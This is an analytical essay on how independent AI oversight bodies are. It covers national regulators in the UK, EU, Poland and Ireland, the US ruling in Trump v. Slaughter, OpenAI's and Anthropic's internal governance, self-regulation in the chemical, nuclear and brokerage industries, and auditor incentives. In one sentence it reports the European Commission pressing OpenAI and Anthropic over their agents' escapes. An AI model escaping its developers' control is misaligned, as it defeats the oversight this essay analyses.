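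Because the institute is inside government, officials can share secret intelligence with it and its staff can warn a minister directly. This arrangement suits a body that advises the government about AI companies better than it suits a regulator, especially one that has to examine the government's own use of AI. If that regulator were part of a ministry that promotes AI in public services, the ministry would be responsible for finding fault with its own programme. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, has called for an independent public authority with enforcement powers over AI in the UK, including its use across the public sector, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group*.

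The EU AI Office has a stronger legal footing, because the AI Act gives it tasks, but it is not a separate agency. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study by the European policy institute interface, describes it as a unit of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and notes that people have questioned its independence for that reason. The EU treaties make the Commission's members independent of national governments, which protects the office from pressure from those governments but not from the Commission's own priorities. The Commission writes the rules, promotes the industry and decides whether to fine it. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems as part of a package to cut regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive.

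If the office moved out of the Commission, it would need new legislation to demand documents and impose fines, because those powers belong to the Commission. Companies might also take a small agency less seriously than an institution that has fined large technology firms before.

### What the AI Act requires of national authorities

While the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national authorities supervise most products built with AI, particularly "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and policing. Article 70 of the AI Act requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties, and each country must give its authorities enough money, equipment and expert staff.

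The article leaves the form open, and a country may choose any public body. Nizioł (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Development and Safety Committee as a New Oversight Body*, fills the gap with a test that Polish scholars developed for financial supervisors:

- Organisational independence: nobody elsewhere in the administration can steer the body's decisions through internal instructions.
- Financial independence: it has enough money to work steadily and to grow.
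- Programmatic independence: it decides what to supervise.
- Methodological independence: it decides how.

Poland's first plans, set out in a bill of February 2025, were for a new AI commission, KRiBSI, with its own office. The lower house of parliament would appoint and dismiss the chair, who could lose the post early only on grounds listed in the law. The chair could not belong to a political party. Nizioł concluded that the design broadly met the AI Act's criteria.

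The Ministry of Finance then objected to the cost. By September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs wanted 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years and an office of 100 people by 2027. The finance ministry argued that the AI Act did not require Poland to create a new agency, and proposed giving the work to the digital ministry or, later, the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry drafted two versions of the bill, and in February 2026 a government committee approved the cheaper one. The commission would still make the decisions, but a unit of the digital ministry would handle daily enforcement. The ten-year budget fell by 38%, to about €65 million, and the staffing target fell to 70.

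The last change, though small on paper, concerned authority over personnel in the ministry's unit. An earlier draft had given it to the commission's chair alone. The late-February draft, which parliament had yet to consider, left it with the ministry's director general, who would only have to act "in cooperation" with the chair. The draft also declares that the ministry's employees are independent when they work for the commission. That may do little to reassure an inspector who wants to investigate a project the ministry favours, since the director general would have the main say over that inspector's next promotion.

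The finance ministry cut the commission's independence, apparently to save money, and there is no sign that it wanted to control the commission. The resulting staff of 70 would still be more than twice that of Spain's AI supervisory agency in mid-2025. A poorly funded independent agency could easily catch less wrongdoing than a well-staffed ministry unit, except perhaps in cases the ministry would rather not investigate.

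In September 2025 Ireland gave supervisory powers to 13 existing bodies and announced a national AI office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them, supply technical expertise and deal with the EU. The office would have no supervisory powers of its own. In October the office was part of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told a parliamentary committee that it should instead be an independent body with its own budget and commissioner. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, which has its own duties under the AI Act, asked for ring-fenced funding over several years.

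A government would find it harder to pressure 13 regulators than one. But most of them know little about AI and would depend on the central office for expertise, so a department that neglected the office would weaken them all. An enterprise department also has to attract employers, and many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The council's proposal would at least stop one minister from being responsible for both attracting employers and overseeing the office.

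### Who can fire an American regulator

The United States used to address this problem with independent commissions. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for a cause listed in law. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not wield the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members a president could not remove over policy disagreements.

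The Court later narrowed the exception in *Seila Law* (2020), when it let the president remove the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau despite a similar protection, as Tech Policy Press recounts. A commission with several members was still the obvious model for an AI regulator.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that too. In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues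 companies, all of which the Court counted as executive power.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the founding generation disagreed about it. She also objected that the majority exempted the Federal Reserve. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI commission could hardly claim.

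The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out what Congress can still do. It could require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. These rules can block rash decisions but can't make a commission act, so a president who wanted no AI enforcement could leave seats empty until the commission lacked a quorum.

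Another option is a body that belongs to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, is outside the president's control, and only impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress can remove its head. A similar AI office could test models and report its findings, but it probably couldn't fine anyone. There seems to be little room for such bodies, according to the National Law Review. The dissenters even listed the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents and makes recommendations, among the agencies the ruling might affect. If they are right, an AI accident investigator inside the executive branch would have no secure protection from dismissal, however limited its powers.

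Tech Policy Press expected less to change, arguing that the agencies can still do their jobs, and they do still have the legal powers to do so. Lawfare pointed to an early sign of a shift at the FTC, a policy statement asserting that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Trump has been trying to remove those laws since 2025. The policy statement is weak evidence on its own, and the FTC might have taken that position anyway.

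The decision rules out a popular proposal for regulating AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had suggested a licensing system under an "independent oversight body", and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that private auditors under government supervision are now the best remaining way to put some distance between politicians and AI companies. A president cannot dismiss a private auditor's managers, and a contract could require a formal process before the government ends it.

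His main evidence is a 2026 case in which a government was too harsh on a company rather than too lenient. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, three days after their launch. In practice, the company had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail, and outsiders had no independent assessment they could use to check either side's account. Politicians who can fire an agency's head at will can use the agency to punish companies they dislike as well as to protect those they favour.

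Wilf-Townsend concedes that private auditors bring other problems, above all when companies choose and pay them, and that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency. A government office would still have to license the auditors, so politicians would keep some influence, though they would have fewer chances to use it.

The ruling applies only to the federal government. California's attorney general is elected and does not answer to the president, so state enforcement offers some of the independence from the president that federal law no longer allows, as long as the state laws remain in force.

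### Do formal protections work?

Political scientists have studied the independence of European regulators in telecoms, energy, finance and other sectors. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) introduced the standard measure of formal independence. The measure scores the laws governing a regulator on the status of its head and board, its relationship with the government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. Gilardi found that governments gave economic regulators more formal independence than those responsible for matters such as food safety or the environment. The likely reason is that investors in newly opened markets wanted assurance that politicians would not change the rules after they had invested.

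The index covers only what the law provides. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared formal independence with how a small set of West European regulators worked in practice, and found that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Actual independence also depended on a regulator's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of political actors who could block a change in policy.

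Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more encouraging result in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013). They used data on the appointment of chief executives at West European regulators as a stand-in for actual independence. Regulators with stronger formal protection tended to be more independent, as did those in countries with a stronger rule of law and more actors able to block change. The two studies are compatible, because legal protection can help on average even though some protected regulators act less independently than some unprotected ones.

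Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015) examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. It found that the more independent an agency was by law, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. A government that cannot fire an agency's head later has more reason to appoint a political ally. A law that protects the head of an AI watchdog from removal but lets one minister make the appointment could therefore do less to secure the watchdog's independence than its drafters hope.

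None of these studies covers AI, and all of them use rough measures. The party ties of an agency's chief executive reveal little about how hard its inspectors press a company, and an obedient head who never gives ministers a reason to intervene can look independent. But the finding about the rule of law fits recent American experience. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government agency. After Ronald Reagan fired a group of them and drew a bipartisan outcry, presidents mostly left them in place. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 without the required notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

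### Answering to someone

The best argument against insulating a watchdog is democratic. Voters can't remove a regulator they never elected, and if the president can't either, nobody is clearly to blame when it fails. Roberts relied on this argument in *Slaughter*, reasoning that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. He added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. The democratic argument is especially strong for AI, because a decision to hold back a model is only partly technical. It also requires weighing a risk of harm against benefits that people may want, and experts have no special authority over that choice.

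Slaughter replied that presidents can now fire watchdogs "who won't put politics over principle, and replace them with lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Gingerich makes the same case. Elections hold rulers accountable to voters, but between elections one part of the state has to check another, and voters cannot judge a government on failures that nobody was free to report.

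An insulated body can also answer to parliament, whose committees can question its head in public, and to the courts, where companies and sometimes citizens can challenge its decisions. If it must publish its reasons, both committees and judges can examine them. But few legislators can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one, and courts mostly hear from companies that think a regulator did too much, because a regulator that does nothing often leaves no decision to challenge. Published reasons are probably the most useful of the three checks, since outside experts can read them too.

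Elected politicians can still decide how much risk the public should accept without controlling the evidence about that risk. A minister who releases a model for public use despite a bad test result can defend that choice to voters. But if the minister can fire the tester or block publication of the result, voters may never learn that the minister made a choice. The American centre currently has no protection against either. The administration can replace its head at any time, and Congress had to ask in August why the centre's reports had stopped, as ABC News reported.

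## Oversight bodies set up by AI companies and by the industry

A company can keep its watchdog free from political control by setting it up itself, but the watchdog then depends on the company. Managers, directors or shareholders can usually replace its members, ignore its advice or stop funding it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety.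 But directors who tried to stop a dangerous release would face the same staff and investors, many of whom would own shares.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee also gained the power to delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported.

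The committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and can appoint or remove all its directors. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. None of the other company bodies described here has such direct power over a model.

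OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, but the launch goes ahead unless it steps in. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. When the Associated Press interviewed the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in 2025, he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has used its power or, if it hasn't, whether it saw no need to or was reluctant to.

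The Foundation's board could presumably replace the committee's members, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation also owned 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, so a costly delay would reduce the money it has for charity. OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum probably helps too, because an elected official would have grounds to object if OpenAI weakened the committee.

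Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can judge whether a test was any good, but it deprives the American testing centre, a small public body, of his help with testing. He remains a senior adviser there, although OpenAI Foundation noted that he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that earn no money but give it the right to elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven directors), according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the company's stock-market listing. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. Investors who bought shares in November 2026 therefore can't replace the board if it puts safety ahead of profit.

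The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). Neil Shah, a global health specialist, is chair. In late October 2026 the other trustees were Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. Founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

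The trust's majority on the board is only one seat, so it matters that one of its four directors, the "designated" director, is subject to an exception. If the trust names this director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch story. Nasdaq normally expects a nominating committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reported. A senior manager therefore has a say over the seat that decides the trust's majority.

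An empty seat can deprive an oversight body of its majority on a company's board. Anthropic announced that the trust's directors had become a majority for the first time when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined its board. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

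The trust can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. Both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This exception is well chosen, because a company in a race will be tempted to make that argument. In other cases, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would, and the model could launch before they succeeded.

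It is unclear how easily investors could abolish the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who had worked on the trust's design explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds, and that a few investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach them. Anthropic partly answered this objection in October 2026 by publishing the trust agreement with its listing documents.

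Few people can go to court to enforce the agreement. Outside investors can sue only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, such a stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding entity can also sue, but members of the public can't.

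### Meta's trust fund and Google's nine-day council

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. It has handled cases about AI-generated images, but it doesn't assess the safety of Meta's models. It is relevant to AI watchdogs because of how Meta funds it. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust with its own trustees, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a ruling. It can still weaken the board by declining to add more when the fund runs low, but that takes longer than cutting an annual budget.

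The board has less authority than its funding might suggest. In an amendment to the trust deed, Meta and any other funders commit that they "intend to follow the Oversight Board's individual content decisions" (Oversight Board, 2023). The commitment does not extend to the board's wider policy recommendations, which are only advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board continued to decide cases, and in April it complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure. It could overturn decisions on particular posts under the new rules but had no power to restore the previous rules.

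Google's council had no such protection. On 26 March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to advise on AI ethics. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

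The protesters were objecting to a member, James, and Google doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid an unwelcome finding. Still, Google was able to end the council with a single announcement. The council had no charter, money of its own or fixed terms that could have forced Google to replace James instead. Under the White House accord, Google has now promised an independent board committee, which would at least have legal duties to the company.

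### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also set up a body together, as four did when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among those six. The members pay for the Forum, which funds some research and publishes technical reports. Since March 2025 it has also run an agreement under which members tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

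The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside testing is typical of its publications. It distinguishes assessors who check a company's own tests from those who apply different methods or supply skills the company lacks. Much of its advice is good. For instance, it advises assessors to repeat tests whose results fall close to a danger threshold, and to watch for companies that treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. But the report describes what members do or have considered "rather than prescribed standards", and it leaves each developer to decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessor should go.

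A member that ignored the report would not be breaking any rule. The Forum doesn't fine its members, and an expelled member could keep selling its models to the same customers. This is normal for a trade association, and becomes a problem only if politicians treat membership as a sign that somebody is checking the company.

### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members agreed to follow codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and process safety, and reported on their own progress. In the 1990s no outsider checked those reports, and the association did not expel any member for failing to meet the codes.

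Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took government data on toxic emissions from roughly 3,600 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

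Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But their companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds.

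One plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the firm that has it, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies might police themselves fairly well against failures that would ruin their business, such as the theft of a model, and less well against harm to everybody else.

Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical firm lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. The programme apparently reassured investors even though, on the best available estimates, it had not made its members' plants cleaner. The association later required independent certification of members' management systems.

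### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every operator belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at a site, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but it has announced them at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant hears its grade in front of peers who understand what it means.

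A poor grade also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, describes a case that shows how these parts depend on one another. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little until the federal regulator closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top two executives soon left.

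The American nuclear industry's record since 1979 is good. Its reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because there are no American operators outside it for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance to electricity deregulation and mergers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's lid, damage that both INPO's peer reviews and the regulator had missed.

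### Stockbrokers: self-policing backed by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for about 3,300 American brokerage firms. It can fine firms, suspend brokers and bar them for life. A firm that deals with the public generally has to be a FINRA member, so expulsion can end its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

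The SEC's supervision became much tougher after a failure by FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices, from which they profited, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The association had the data and had not acted. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had been too close to the dealers, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on policing the market.

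FINRA's results are still mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records to follow everyone registered as a financial adviser between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and prior offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found work in the industry again within a year. Most self-regulatory bodies don't offer records that would allow such a study, but FINRA's records did not stop firms from hiring people with a history of misconduct.

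### What AI companies lack

All three industries had a shared reputation to protect, but the chemical firms' pollution did not improve. The nuclear operators and brokers also had inspectors, serious consequences for poor performers and a public regulator able to step in. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found further evidence that penalties matter. Responsible Care tended to attract dirtier firms, while a forestry programme whose association did expel members attracted cleaner ones, which suggests that a code without penalties appeals most to companies with poor records.

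AI companies share a reputation only in part. A disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all, and the European Commission is already pressing both OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes of their agents. But a business that relies on one company's model can often switch to a rival's within days, whereas the nuclear operators of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and gained few customers when another operator had to close a reactor. An AI company may therefore lose from a competitor's catastrophe and still profit from that competitor's smaller failures, especially its delays.

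AI companies barely inspect one another. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Each found faults that were useful for the other to know about. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with harmful requests. This was an encouraging but voluntary pilot, and it covered only models already on sale. In nuclear power, INPO teams watch how a plant's staff work, but no AI company has let a rival's engineers do the equivalent in its laboratory. Trade secrets make that harder in AI than in nuclear power, where operators had much less to lose by sharing their methods.

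AI companies that fall short of industry norms currently face little penalty. No licence depends on membership of the Forum, and the industry has no equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual insurer.

Whether self-regulation works may depend most on the government regulator behind it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, models a self-regulatory body that acts in its members' interests. The body investigates fraud less often than customers would want. If the government can add its own investigations, the body increases enforcement just enough to keep the government out. The government then rarely has to investigate, but only because its threat to do so is credible. In Europe such a threat now exists, at least for AI models on the market. In the United States, the president has told the companies to police themselves,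 and state laws mostly punish broken promises and missing reports.

### The case for industry oversight

Companies that favour self-policing have a reasonable argument. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the firms that build them, and public bodies struggle to match those firms' pay. An industry body, like other voluntary schemes, can also change quickly, and companies may speak more freely to it than to a regulator that could fine them or a public body that might have to disclose what it learns. INPO's inspectors get candid answers partly because their reports stay private. Even Brundage and colleagues, who distrust companies "checking their own homework", want private auditors because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility.

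Expertise is the strongest argument for industry self-regulation, but it supports using industry's people more than letting industry decide. INPO borrows engineers from rival plants, and a public AI inspectorate could borrow staff in the same way if it kept them away from their own employers' models. Speed is a weaker argument, since companies can relax a voluntary standard as fast as they can tighten it. Confidentiality does help companies share warnings, and the Forum's information agreement is probably its most useful work. But the nuclear industry could keep its reports from the public at an acceptable risk because a federal inspector was already in the plant, and the Forum's members have no such inspector.

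A tougher Forum would need legal protection, because competitors who agree to delay their products, or to shut out a firm that refuses, risk breaking competition law. Courts have given securities self-regulators some protection from that law because the SEC supervises them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA, one of those self-regulators, probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. If Congress gave an AI industry body the power to shut a company out of the market, a government agency would probably have to review those decisions too, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss that agency's leaders.

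## Who pays the watchdog

An outside auditor has its own staff and managers, but the company it examines usually pays for the audit. That company also chose the auditor and can choose a different one next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that this auditee-pays model is common in financial accounting, food safety, timber certification and carbon offsets. The model is also spreading in AI, because each company hires its own auditor under the White House accord.

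An auditor in this position rarely needs to lie. It can call a serious fault an "area for improvement", accept a manager's explanation that it would normally check, or stop testing once the results look good.

### The price of a frank report

Suppose an auditor has found something its client will hate. If it softens the finding, there is a chance *p* that somebody detects this, and the auditor then suffers a loss *L* in damages, fines and lost clients. If it reports frankly, there is a chance *q* that the client drops it. It would then lose a yearly profit *m* for the *n* years it had expected to keep the client. For an auditor that cares only about money, a frank report pays only if

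*p* × *L* ≥ *q* × *n* × *m*

In an invented example, a client brings an auditor $2 million of profit a year, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five more years. A frank report has an even chance of ending the relationship, so it costs the auditor an average of 0.5 × 5 × $2 million, or $5 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being detected, the loss after detection must exceed $100 million for a frank report to be more profitable. If the chance is 50%, the loss must exceed only $10 million.

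Each common reform changes one of these quantities. Requiring companies to change auditors every few years reduces *n*, heavier penalties increase *L*, and having a second team repeat some of the work increases *p*. If someone other than the company assigns the auditor, *q* falls close to zero, and even a small risk of exposure can make it worthwhile for the auditor to be frank.

Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large auditors should be more honest, because they have many other clients to lose if a scandal breaks. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen doesn't fit this argument well. It earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and the firm collapsed in 2002. The partners who handled Enron probably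 had much more at stake in that one client than Andersen as a whole did. Checks on whether a watchdog depends too much on one client should therefore cover the people who write its reports as well as the firm.

Auditors may also soften their findings without meaning to. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But many auditors would be ashamed to sign a misleading report, and some will be frank even when it costs them money. The condition describes the financial pressure on an auditor, and we can't use it to predict what a particular one will do.

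That pressure is probably strong in AI because *p* is low. Few outsiders can see the evidence behind an auditor's conclusion, and the company may have replaced the model before anyone tries to repeat the tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

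The rules for auditors looked strict, but the regulator trusted their reports so little that it barely reviewed them. An audit team had to include people with degrees in four relevant subjects and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip it of its certification for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plant owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than an auditor would need to spend on taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all their readings. Plant owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

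Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 of these at random for a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
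- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the agency would repeat.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

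Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced checks at a random sample of the plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a spotless result would have attracted more attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

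Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

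In the condition above, random assignment and central payment reduced *q*, the repeat checks increased *p*, and accuracy pay increased *L*. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not separate the effects experimentally, though other evidence suggested that accuracy pay helped on its own. The old system already limited *n* to three years and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certification, yet more than a quarter of audits were still false. Mandatory rotation did little good while plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the reports.

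### With few auditors and few companies

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several important ways. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and not many more organisations can examine them properly.

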